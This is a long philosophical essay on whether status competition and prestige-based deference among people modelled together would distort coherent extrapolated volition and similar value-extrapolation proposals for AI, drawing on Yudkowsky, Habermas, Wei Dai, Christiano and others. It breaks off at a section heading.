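# Status competition in procedures that extrapolate people's values together

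## What extrapolating values means and where other people come in

To extrapolate someone's values is to work out what that person would want under better conditions, for instance with more knowledge or more time to think. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what is good for a person and what makes an act right. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because a sufficiently powerful AI would need some aim, and giving it a list of present-day values is risky. A stock example in this literature is that if the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolation is a way to let the values improve before anyone acts on them.

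Some versions of the idea extrapolate each person's values separately, while others include the influence people would have on one another as they developed. In ordinary life, people who influence one another also compete for standing and listen more closely to those who have it. It is an open question whether improved people would do the same and, if they did, whether the outcome would depend on who had gained standing.

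### Fred and the two boxes

The usual example of extrapolating someone's values comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could still give him box A because he asked for it, but that would be a strange kind of help. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was.

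This is about as easy as extrapolation gets. For a harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines rather than a few missing facts, acquire new skills and face moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, all of which would take years. His learning could also go in more than one direction, so different possible Freds would write different AIs. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from the present Fred to an answer a *dynamic*, and he uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the answer to the present Fred. Box B is a short distance away, but at a long distance Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible.

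The diamond case involves only Fred. In the second case, he would learn disciplines and moral arguments, which people normally pick up from teachers, friends and opponents. A procedure could in principle add this knowledge directly to a model of Fred's mind without including anyone else, so its designer has to decide whether to include those other people.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

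Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. He defines it in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it clause by clause. The first four clauses list the ways the procedure should improve people.

The diamond example falls under "knew more." "Thought faster" covers thinking both longer and better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.

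The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with desires that a person would disown. Suppose that Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The same treatment could apply to vanity, but only for people who wish they cared less about being admired.

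The next phrase, "had grown up farther together", means that the procedure has to try to extrapolate how people would interact, rather than who each person would become if they made their decisions alone. Yudkowsky wants this partly for realism, since people predictably interact, and partly because he expects some social forces to make people nicer. But the extrapolated people may judge some social processes not worth extrapolating, and his example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Competition for status looks like another candidate for exclusion, though Yudkowsky does not discuss it.

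The remaining clauses concern what to do with the results, and they rely on two measures. *Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolation could come out in different ways. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random or too hard to compute. Where humanity's course has a lot of spread, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. The wishes must also have little spread and no serious self-contradiction, which Yudkowsky calls "muddle". A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one in 60%, so coherence is not the same as a majority vote. It is also not guaranteed to exist. Yudkowsky explains, in a remark reproduced in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the AI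 should act only on the coherent parts of a volition.

The third technical term is the *initial dynamic*, the first extrapolation procedure, which the programmers write. It mainly works out what procedure people would want in its place, so it may replace itself entirely. It can therefore correct the programmers' mistakes, provided that it works well enough to find them. Extrapolated people who saw that status was distorting their conclusions could choose a successor that corrects for it, but they would make that choice under the first procedure, with whatever distortion it contains.

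Yudkowsky did not mean any of this as a finished specification. He calls spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and while writing the essay he decided that his detailed rules for how much action a given level of agreement permits mostly belonged to a later stage.

### What became of "together"

Yudkowsky's later statement of CEV omits the fourth clause. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on an explanatory website, gives three conditions: people would know everything that the AI knew; they would think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments; and they would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. The AI would then do what most existing humans would predictably want in common if extrapolated this way. The page describes the directions of extrapolation "on an individual level" and does not discuss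 how people would develop in one another's company. A copy on the discussion forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky et al. last updated in August 2023, opens with the same three conditions.

The omission is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky changed his mind, since the page gives no argument against the clause and he may have wanted a shorter formula. LessWrong's general summary of CEV, last edited in April 2026, still quotes the 2004 wording with "together", so people who discuss "CEV" may have different procedures in mind.

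The later wording suggests a middle course. Someone could consider *all the arguments*, including those other people would have made, without learning who made each one or how many admirers that person had. A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, adds that the procedure needs some way to tell valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds". Its extreme example is a rotating pattern of pixels that in effect hacks the viewer's brain. A famous name is a much milder influence, but it can also change someone's mind without giving them a reason.

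### Real people and modelled people

A related proposal, the *long reflection*, has people do the thinking themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice*, in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. He writes that once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe, it can take its time to reflect on what it truly desires and which possible future would best realize its potential. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that this reflection should come before any ambitious and possibly irreversible project, such as arranging the universe's resources to suit human values. Estimates of the time needed, collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the more modest step of postponing irreversible decisions so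 that humanity has more time to deliberate.

In the long reflection, real people talk to one another, whereas CEV predicts what they would come to want without consulting them. Yudkowsky describes a detailed attempt to extrapolate individual minds "and their social interaction", though he thinks a rough statistical picture of the population might be enough. He also hopes to extrapolate people's values without creating conscious simulated people.

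This difference matters a good deal for status, because participants in a long reflection would bring their present reputations, wealth and offices with them, and no one could remove these by editing a model. Rules and institutions would have to restrain rank, as they do now. A long reflection would also happen only once, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether a conclusion had won on its merits or because of who supported it. A designer of CEV could start the modelled people as equals, run the development many times with different people in prominent positions, and compare the results. This would require a model good enough to predict how people would treat one another, and Yudkowsky himself says that predicting social interaction is probably intractable, though no more so than predicting a single person's volition.

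### Status, prestige and dominance

*Status* is a person's standing in the eyes of others, which brings attention, deference and influence. Psychologists often define it by influence. Cheng et al. (2010) write that it can mean the degree of influence someone has over resource allocation, conflicts and group decisions. They add that even the most egalitarian foragers show differences in status, often despite norms that partly suppress them.

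People can gain rank through dominance or prestige, a distinction that comes from Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*. *Dominance* is rank that rests on force or the threat of force. *Prestige* is deference that people give freely to someone they think skilled, wise or admirable. At a village meeting, people may give way to a bully out of fear and to the best hunter out of respect. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, describe dominance as the use of intimidation to induce fear and prestige as the sharing of expertise to gain respect. Researchers still use the distinction, for example Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, which studies rural Colombian communities.

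Dominance is easier to keep out of an extrapolation than prestige. Modelled people need not be able to hurt one another, and hardly anyone would endorse a value because its advocate had threatened them. Prestige requires no force, and it exists partly because it helps people learn. Henrich and Gil-White argue that people want to copy the most successful individuals around them, and flatter those individuals to stay close to them. Newcomers can then see who receives deference and copy that person before judging the person's skill. This is worrying for extrapolation because a person can gain followers simply by already having some.

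### Status as a motive and status as a weight

Status could return to an extrapolation in two ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Status could return as a motive, when people argue to gain standing. The essay *Social Status Follow-up Thoughts* reports a strong version of this idea from Jean-Louis Dessalles, who studies the evolution of language. He holds that people offer information to others ultimately because they gain prestige by doing so. Status could also return as a weight, when a view spreads because of who holds it. A person's *deference weight* is how much that person's view counts when someone else revises their own.

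The desire for status and the weight people give to a view because of who holds it can occur separately. A philosopher might enter an anonymous essay contest purely to become famous, and the judges might be persuaded by the argument alone. A moral teacher who died two hundred years ago cannot be seeking status, but readers may still accept her view of animals because it was hers. An extrapolation that removed everyone's vanity would remove the philosopher's motive but leave the teacher's influence untouched.

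A toy calculation shows what weight can do. Suppose that three people discuss what percentage of the reachable galaxies humanity should leave alone. Ana and Ben say 0 and Chloe says 90. Each of them then moves to a weighted average of the three opinions:

new view = *w*(Ana) × 0 + *w*(Ben) × 0 + *w*(Chloe) × 90

All three people use the same weights, which add up to 1, and nobody offers a new argument in any of these cases. With equal weights, everyone ends at 30. If Chloe has prestige and her weight is 0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others, everyone ends at 54. If Ana has the 0.6 instead, everyone ends at 18.

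All three discussions end in complete agreement, so each would pass a test for coherence. Yudkowsky dislikes giving wiser and kinder people a larger say in the initial dynamic, because it smacks of disenfranchisement. But giving everyone an equal vote after the discussion wouldn't remove Chloe's extra influence, which comes in before any votes are counted. Spread offers only partial protection. If chance decides whether Chloe or Ana gains prestige, the extrapolation could come out at 54 or at 18, and the AI should notice this and leave the matter open. If Chloe would predictably gain it, say because she is charming, the AI would see a confident and unanimous 54 with no spread.

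The answer 54 could still be right. Chloe may have thought about galaxies for longer than the others, and if so, they might be right to follow her. The calculation shows only that agreement among extrapolated people can depend on rank, and that we can't tell from the agreement alone whether it did.

The 2004 text does not specify the order in which its clauses apply, and people who "grow up together" presumably influence one another while they are still improving. To give social extrapolation its best chance, suppose the improvement comes first, so that everyone is already well informed, clear-headed and closer to the person they wish to be when they meet. The question is then whether their interaction produces differences in rank that change the output. The fair comparison is with the same people hearing the same arguments, but with nobody given extra weight because of rank.

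## The case for extrapolating people together

The easiest way to keep status competition out of an extrapolation is to extrapolate each person separately. Yudkowsky considered this in 2004 and decided against it, partly because he thought people benefit from each other's company and partly because he thought starting with separate extrapolations would be impossible to undo.

### The padded cell

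Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to be realistic, which rules out extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Someone who reaches sixty after decades of friendship, work and argument differs from someone who spent them thinking in isolation, and you were only likely to become the first. The isolated thinker might know just as much and reason just as well, but it would be odd to call her conclusions yours.

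This appeal to realism would also justify including the effects of advertising, since advertising is part of the life you would have led. But few people would want an AI to act on what advertising would have made of them. CEV already departs from realism when it gives people knowledge they would never have acquired. So the case for extrapolating people together has to rest mainly on Yudkowsky's other reason, the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness". A meme here is an idea or habit that spreads from person to person, and a memetic force is whatever helps some memes spread further than others.

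He only hints at what these forces are. He thinks humanity's moral memes have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he points out that people still alive in 2004 could remember black passengers having to ride in the back of the bus. Moral change of this kind often involves hearing from the people whom the old arrangement harmed, which is hard for someone extrapolated alone. Elsewhere he worries that only 20% of people may care about being nice, and that this minority may account for all the famous acts of kindness that everyone likes to remember and retell. If so, many people might turn out selfish when extrapolated alone. But a general preference for retelling stories about kindness would be a social force that could make a population kinder than its typical member.

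Kinder people would also be more likely to agree. In Yudkowsky's example, the hatred between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast cancels out, because each side wants the other to lose. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong is less hopeful. In a post titled *CEV*, he imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. One can tell very little from their ideologies about how they treat the people around them, and any of them could be rude or compassionate. But if each could redesign the universe, their plans would differ enormously, and in almost every case one person's paradise would be hell for the others. Armstrong thinks the phrase "had grown up farther together" merely obscures how hard it would be to combine these ideals. He would prefer to find what humanity agrees on first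 and extrapolate afterwards.

Commenters on *CEV* disagree about how much extrapolating people together would help. One expects extrapolated people to compromise on shared goals, because cooperation has increased over history. Another points out that living together quickly makes people *behave* alike, while their values converge much more slowly and with less control. This is a problem for the argument from niceness. Neighbours learn to be polite whatever they believe, but CEV would act on what people value, so it needs their values to converge. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that extrapolating people together would make this happen, although experiments on what discussion adds can test parts of the claim.

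### The one-way hatch

An AI could instead give each person their own extrapolated wish, and anyone who wanted to live by majority decision could still choose to. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a sensible arrangement to end up with but a bad one to start with.

Before an AI could extrapolate people individually, Yudkowsky argues, its programmers would have to decide what counts as an individual, how to divide the world among individuals, and what happens when their wishes conflict. Each person's volition would then control only that person's share, so nobody inside the arrangement would have the authority to revise these rules, and any mistake in them would last forever. A collective procedure produces a single output, which can be anything people agree on, including a decision to split up and leave one another alone. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch" because a collective procedure can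 turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. If only the reverse were possible, he says, he would recommend starting with individuals.

In his example, the programmers could begin with the humans alive today and let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. A procedure that extrapolates people individually would need the right answer about chimpanzees from the start.

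Yudkowsky prints an exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable with the power this gives majorities. He admits that an extrapolated majority could coerce a minority, and that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even considering the one-way argument. But he isn't sure that libertarianism is correct, and he thinks someone who is unsure should choose the starting point that people can later reverse.

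The same dispute appears in the comments on *CEV*. One commenter would run a separate CEV for each community of humans. The objection is that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that made them want to flee from it. The commenter replies that this worry applies to every design, because nobody has all the relevant knowledge in advance. That is fair, but some designs make mistakes harder to correct than others.

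I think the one-way argument is sound, but it does not support extrapolating people *together*. It concerns who makes the final decision, while the padded cell concerns how people develop before they make it. A procedure could extrapolate eight billion people in separate padded cells and then combine the results into one decision. That decision could rewrite the rules, or even order a second extrapolation in which everyone meets.

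The argument also assumes that people who had developed together would still be willing to separate if that were better for them. The rules would allow it, but the people deciding would already have influenced one another. If most of them deferred to a few admired figures who liked the collective arrangement, they might never separate.

### Infants extrapolated alone

One of Yudkowsky's arguments against purely individual extrapolation concerns a six-month-old baby. Adults expect a baby to grow into a person with a language, friends and moral opinions. But this expectation comes from human genes and human parents, and he doubts that it exists anywhere in the baby's own mind. An AI that consulted only the baby's volition might therefore make the baby vastly more capable without turning it into someone we would recognize as a human adult. He raises a similar concern about people with brain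 damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the "moral and social complexity" to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

He does not claim to know the right answer. A thirty-second-century civilization might see nothing wrong with letting such minds go their own way, or it might require every mind to reach a certain maturity before choosing its own path, as a six-year-old has to grow up first. He objects that an individual procedure would settle the matter before anyone had thought about it, because anything outside the infant would count only if something in the infant's own volition called for it.

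The case shows that people need other people *at some stage* to develop human values, but it shows much less about adults. A forty-year-old who enters a padded cell already has a language, a moral vocabulary and memories of the objections people have raised when arguing with her. Extrapolating her alone would cut off new influences but keep the old ones.

The infant example is also a problem for anyone who hopes that people could develop together as equals. A baby learns from its parents long before it can judge whether to trust them, and they learn far less about values from the baby. Most people think the child is better off for this extremely unequal influence. So unequal influence isn't always bad, and a defender of social extrapolation has to explain which kinds to keep.

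### Habermas against private reasoning

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose in an *original position*, an imagined situation in which nobody knows their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes parties who receive a list of the major conceptions of justice and choose the one that best enables them to pursue their aims and fundamental interests. Nobody knows anything that would set them apart from the others, so one reader can carry out the whole exercise alone.

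In *Communicative Ethics*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) objects to settling shared principles in this way. He directs the objection at Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could will that everyone follow the same rule. Kant addressed this test to a single "you", which suggests that each person could apply it privately. According to Habermas, Kant could believe this only because he assumed that people live in broadly similar conditions and have similar interests. You can then work out what I would accept by imagining yourself in my place, but if our conditions and interests differ, you will bring your own outlook with you.

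Suppose a city official wants every family to wait five days for a burial permit. He imagines belonging to a religious minority and decides that the wait would be a nuisance. A member of that minority could tell him that her religion requires burial within a day, and that the rule would make her fail in a duty to her dead father. The official might never have thought of this objection, however long he thought about it alone, because he was imagining her situation with his own idea of what a funeral is for.

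Habermas therefore replaces Kant's private test with a discussion. Under his principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, meaning an exchange of reasons about what to do. Principle (U) adds that they would have to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm. They must also be willing to revise how they describe themselves and one another.

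Rawls replied in 1995 that his original position and Habermas's ideal discourse have "different aims and roles" (quoted on the blog Socioproctology, 2026). If the original position is only a way of representing a fair choice of principles, it needn't describe how citizens should talk to each other, and Rawls can welcome discussion elsewhere. He does so in a 1997 essay included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), where he accepts the need for "full and open discussion" in what he calls the background culture, which includes churches, universities and other associations. Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, reads the same essay as implying that a well-ordered society would be a deliberative democracy. Saward (2002) goes further and describes the original position itself as a model of an ideal dialogue, but parties who know nothing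 that distinguishes them would have little to tell one another.

In the original position, nobody can defer to Chloe, the charming speaker in the earlier example about galaxies, or learn from what she has been through, because nobody knows who she is. Habermas's participants can learn from her, so he needs some way to keep them from being swayed by her status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists rules that he borrowed from Robert Alexy. Everyone who can speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and no coercion may prevent them from doing so. The aim is that people should be persuaded only by the "unforced force of the better argument".

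These rules are good at keeping out dominance, but prestige could still influence the discussion. Ana and Ben were free to speak and to question Chloe, and nobody threatened them, yet they followed her anyway. But Habermas also wants agreement to rest on reasons and on a "yes" or "no" from each individual that no one else can supply. Someone who agrees only because Chloe agreed has in effect let Chloe answer for them. This standard can be used to judge a discussion, but it doesn't provide a way to bring about one that meets it.

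The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies a similar standard to history, counting a change as moral progress if an ideal conversation among the people it affects would support it. By this standard, agreement among the powerful proves little, because slave owners could debate slavery for a century and reach a consensus without hearing from a single slave. The standard is also the best defence of the padded cell comparison, because a person thinking alone may never learn what the missing speakers would have said.

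However, these ideals don't carry over directly to CEV. A philosopher can define the ideal conversation as one in which rank has no improper influence, but an AI that extrapolates people together has to predict what those particular people would do in a group. If they would defer to the famous, an accurate prediction will include that deference. To remove it, someone has to choose a rule and add it to the extrapolation.

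### Letting people choose which influences count

Yudkowsky answers that the people themselves would choose which social influences count. CEV may exclude some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating, and it counts the forces generated by social interaction only "if we want them to be" counted. In his example, the procedure first determines whether Fred wants a certain desire included in his volition, and only then works out from that volition what kind of AI he wants. It could likewise determine whether people want to be swayed by fame before it works out what they would conclude. Many would presumably not want to be, and status would then cause no trouble.

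It's hard to decide when to ask. Suppose the procedure asks people before they interact. Ana can say that she wants to be influenced by experience and not by charm. But she hasn't met Chloe, so she can't know how much of Chloe's appeal is charm and how much comes from years of thinking about galaxies. She may also not know what to watch for, since people often learn how a kind of influence works by seeing it happen to them or their friends. If she bans all deference to be safe, she may lose something she would have valued.

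Suppose the procedure asks Ana afterwards whether Chloe won her over with arguments or with charm. Ana knows Chloe well by then, but she also admires her, so she will probably say arguments, and she may well believe it. So the people whose influence is in question will have helped decide whether it was legitimate.

Yudkowsky discusses a very similar circularity in defining wisdom. You can't define wisdom by asking what definition you would choose if you were wiser, because you would need the definition first. But you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. That slightly wiser version of you can then choose a second definition, and so on. In his words, the order of evaluation can "iterate into a steady state". For social influence, this would mean that people who had improved separately wrote a first set of rules, interacted under those rules for a while,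 revised them, and repeated the process until they wanted no more changes.

This solves the logical problem, because every revision has an earlier set of rules to start from. It's also better than asking only once, since people could begin cautiously and relax the rules as they learned more. Neither advantage shows that the process would end somewhere good.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide how much weight Chloe's views should carry. Ana and Ben think that everyone should count equally, so each of them proposes one third. Chloe has a high opinion of herself and proposes 0.9. The group takes a weighted average of the proposals, using Chloe's current weight *w*, and the result becomes her weight in the next round:

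new weight = *w* × 0.9 + (1 − *w*) × 1/3

Chloe starts with a weight of one third, like everyone else. Her weight rises to 0.52 after one round, then to 0.63 and 0.69, and eventually settles at about 0.77. This is a steady state, because a group that gives Chloe a weight of 0.77 will also conclude that 0.77 is correct. The group would now say to leave 69% of the galaxies alone, compared with 30% under equal weights. If Chloe had proposed one third like the others, her weight would never have moved.

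The model is crude because Ana and Ben return to the same proposal in every round and never notice what is happening, though better-informed people might. Yudkowsky also warns against telling the procedure to look to whoever judges themselves wiser, so he would not want programmers to write this formula. But people who defer to a confident speaker could produce something like it on their own, and an accurate extrapolation would reproduce it.

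Armstrong makes the general objection in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. If you revise your morality until you no longer feel any urge to revise it, the morality itself determines when you stop. You hope that good starting values will lead to a good result, but the test for stopping doesn't include those values. A nasty CEV would also be coherent and would not lead to further extrapolation.

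He adds that errors tend to make such a process stop too early. Suppose you are trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. This is hard, and it becomes much easier if you drop one of the two values. Once you have dropped it, nothing in what remains is likely to bring it back. In social extrapolation, status is a natural way for this to happen. If an admired speaker persuades everyone early on that cultures don't matter, later rounds will consist of people who no longer care about cultures and see nothing to correct.

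One commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* replies that dropping a value doesn't make a morality consistent with what it was before, so people who compared their new values with their old ones could notice the loss and repair it. This would help if the procedure kept a record of the old values and gave them some authority, but not so much that people could never outgrow a prejudice. Someone responds in the thread that the hard part is defining which changes are legitimate, because humans are very vulnerable to certain kinds of seduction and trickery. Kaj Sotala, also commenting, doubts that values have a final resting point at all and suggests asking what we want the *process* of change to look like. If he is right, the rules about who may influence whom matter even more, because there is no end point that could justify them.

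Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He also considers adding a "Last Judge" from outside the process, who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge could stop a monstrous result. But leaving 69% of the galaxies alone doesn't look any more monstrous than leaving 30% alone, so the judge would have no reason to suspect that Chloe's self-confidence had changed the outcome.

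## The case that interaction brings status competition back

In the examples so far, a charming or self-confident speaker distorts a discussion among people who otherwise just want the right answer. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, thinks few people approach morality this way. In a 2021 essay, he complains that many AI alignment researchers assume people know they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way out of it. He quotes a writer who imagines a ghost version of himself, with unlimited time and patience, that can travel anywhere and replay history with changes. The writer would be inclined to listen if the ghost said "don't." Wei Dai thinks this attitude is common among moral philosophers and on LessWrong, but rare everywhere else.

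### Morality as a status game

For everyone else, he borrows an account from Will Storr's book on status. According to Storr, people display their morality to gain status, and this reward gets them to put other people's interests ahead of their own. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, which found only 31 anonymous ones. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, since someone who gives a kidney to her brother can hardly do so anonymously. Storr thinks the arrangement is useful and credits it with libraries and scholarships. But he also thinks evolution supplies only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and favour your own group, and that each society makes up the rest. In Madagascar, the Malagasy have taboos against eating a blind hen and against sleeping facing west, and such rules feel like facts to most of the people who live by them.

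If Storr is right, more time to think may not help much. Wei Dai used to believe a well-coordinated world could spend centuries or millennia preparing for advanced AI, and he more or less assumed philosophers would eventually converge on moral truth. He now thinks moral change often comes from unstable dynamics that nobody understands well, which has made him more pessimistic about a long reflection. Part of him is more afraid of many futures in which researchers have solved AI alignment than of one in which an AI wipes out biological life.

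One commenter objected that moral philosophers also play a status game, in a tribe that awards status differently. Wei Dai agrees, and has written that LessWrong awards status for careful and skeptical inquiry, and that this must look as absurd from the outside as any other niche game that has spiralled out of control. He also believes that his community has found the one true form of moral progress by luck, though players of other games probably believe the same about theirs. Still, a group that admires people for finding errors in arguments will probably find more of them than one that admires people for their loyalty. So whether a status game leads people away from good answers depends largely on what it rewards.

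Wei Dai has also made a much stronger claim, that people evolved to have morality because it helps them win, or at least not lose, their local status game. Several people disputed this on the EA Forum. One complained that writers in this tradition never define status and use it to explain everything. Another thought that status plays only a small part, because moralities differ mostly with the culture people grow up in, and groups can become extreme because the moderates leave. A third argued that the way humans evolved to think can approximate ideal reasoning in one environment and Machiavellian status-seeking in another, and usually falls somewhere between the two.

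Wei Dai conceded that he had oversimplified. He still thinks status helps explain why communities sometimes adopt extreme values without any apparent philosophical reason, although the departure of moderates could explain some of the same cases. The worry about extrapolation can still hold after this concession, because status can distort morality without being its origin, as long as it is one strong influence among several. The third critic's view is also fairly hopeful for a designer of CEV, who could try to choose an environment that brings out the reasoning.

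### A broth for an ailing parent

Wei Dai says that people in such a game usually compete over some random or historically contingent part of human values, and that the competition then magnifies it, sometimes to an absurd degree. His example is filial piety in China, the respect and care that children owe their parents. It became more and more extreme, until people held up as a moral exemplar someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for an ailing parent. Wei Dai says that this feels like moral progress, not absurdity, from the inside.

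In an invented village, everyone believes that a good child spends an hour a day looking after elderly parents, but also wants to look slightly better than the neighbours. So they all spend seventy minutes, and nobody stands out. If the villagers still believe that an hour is right, the race may stop there, because the extra admiration wouldn't be worth the extra time. But if they come to see seventy minutes as the least a decent child would do, they will need eighty to look good next year, and ninety the year after. An extrapolation could help villagers who still believe in the hour, since they would be glad to stop competing, but those whose beliefs had risen with their behaviour would have nothing to be relieved of.

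The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that beliefs follow behaviour so completely. He thinks of a person as a collection of *subagents*, or parts with different aims. In extreme morality, one part has taken control and overridden others, such as those that don't want to chop off pieces of the body. Something similar happens in a group when people's displays of approval prompt more such displays, until the group goes further than most or even any of its members would like. Ngo's remedy is to replace fear with cooperation, both between people and within each person.

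Wei Dai replied that fear may have little to do with it. Someone in the grip of an extreme morality often feels no conflict and goes along wholeheartedly, believing that they are being a good person or advancing history. He suggested that the parts of a mind implicitly agree that any of them may take over if this seems good for the person's power or status. Ngo answered that this lack of felt conflict is misleading, just as a dictator could make people attend a parade and cheer, then cite it as evidence that his country has no internal conflict. He added that a mind with such an agreement would be very easy to exploit, because a part could gain unlimited power by lying about its intentions.

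Whether extrapolation would help the son who makes the broth depends on whether Ngo or Wei Dai is right. Ngo thinks some part of the son objects to making it. If so, extrapolation should help him, because greater self-knowledge would uncover the objection and he could then give it weight. On Wei Dai's view, there may be no objection to uncover, and extrapolation could even make the son worse. CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a wholeheartedly filial son presumably wishes he were more filial. Wei Dai raises a similar possibility about an AI that does what people ask. People might ask it to make them more moral, and by this they might partly mean having fewer doubts about the beliefs they already hold.

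The parade comparison is inconclusive, because everyone knows that the dictator forces people to attend, whereas Ngo has to infer the coercion inside the son from a theory of how minds work. Better evidence could come from checking whether people drop an extreme practice when nobody is watching or when they learn that their neighbours dislike it too. If they do, Ngo is probably right about that practice. If they keep it up, the result is harder to interpret, because Storr thinks that people who do good in private enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience. Both patterns probably occur, and an extrapolation would have to tell them apart for each person and each value.

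### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed *decoupling* deliberation from competition, so that the results of deliberation don't depend on who is winning the competition. By *deliberation* he means working out what we want, learning about the world, talking to one another and resolving disagreements. *Competition* includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards whichever ideologies spread best, while deliberation pushes them towards views they really believe.

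Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but this would be hard to arrange because they would have to halt military conflict and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano instead proposes that they hand the competition over to AI systems, which earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob can talk at whatever pace they like. Once they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence they have gained. This requires AIs that do what their owners intend and can shield them from the effects of the competition.

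However, Christiano concedes that persuasion often doesn't fit cleanly into either category. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he has experiences she lacks and because someone who takes a view seriously will find better arguments for it. Contact with other people also helps her stay sane and become the person she wants to be. But the same conversations let Bob choose what to tell her, mislead her and play on her fears. They also give him a reason to make himself smarter as quickly as possible, so he can manipulate her before she can manipulate him.

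Christiano considers having Alice and Bob deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They couldn't learn from each other while apart, and either might turn hostile before they met again. They could instead agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Wei Dai says a sane civilization would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but almost nobody is doing so. Christiano expects all of this to be messy and doesn't think full decoupling is possible.

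Power raises a related problem. Alice and Bob might willingly promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will end up more influential, but afterwards the more influential one has less reason to promise this. Christiano suggests they could agree to divide resources later according to a prediction of what they would have decided before knowing the result. CEV could do something similar by modelling people who don't know how rich or powerful they are. This would deal with power that people already have when the conversation starts, but not with prestige they gain during it.

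The two also disagree about how much is at stake. Wei Dai guesses that bad deliberation will destroy more than half of the future's potential value. He compares beliefs to clothes, which people wear partly to send signals, and thinks that standards of reasoning may drift at random as fashions do. Christiano guesses that humanity will lose about 10% of the value to failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. He sees little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding, though he worries that competition now corrects some errors that would otherwise persist. Neither derives his figures from data, so the figures are best read as a measure of how worried each is.

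### What AIs cannot win for us

Wei Dai also tells Christiano that people think and speak in large part because they need to signal intelligence, loyalty, wealth and other attractive qualities, which bring them status, careers, allies and mates. He asks what happens to this motive if AIs take over the competition for resources, and what deliberation looks like without it.

The desire for prestige might fade, but deliberation could then suffer. If people share what they know partly to gain prestige, as Dessalles thinks, few might bother to write down a good argument once nobody cared about prestige. In that case, Christiano's scheme would protect deliberation from competition but also remove one of the main reasons people deliberate.

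People could also go on wanting status and seek it in new ways. An AI can earn money for Alice, but it can't easily win her admiration. If her AI makes a brilliant speech, people may admire the AI or the company that built it. To be admired herself, Alice may have to be interesting, wise or virtuous in person, and conversations about what humanity should do would be a good place to show it. If AIs take over the rest of the competition, moral discussion could therefore be one of the few contests left to humans, and people might compete harder in it than they do now.

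People could also use AIs to help them win the argument. Wei Dai asks elsewhere what will happen when everyone has AI advisers for their status games, including moral philosophy. Alice could ask her AI which position would most impress her friends, and then sincerely come to believe it.

CEV faces a version of the same question, although it has no human economy to hand over. The modelled people don't need to earn a living or win a war, so they would have fewer reasons to compete for resources, but they could still care about one another's opinions.

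### The argument in four steps

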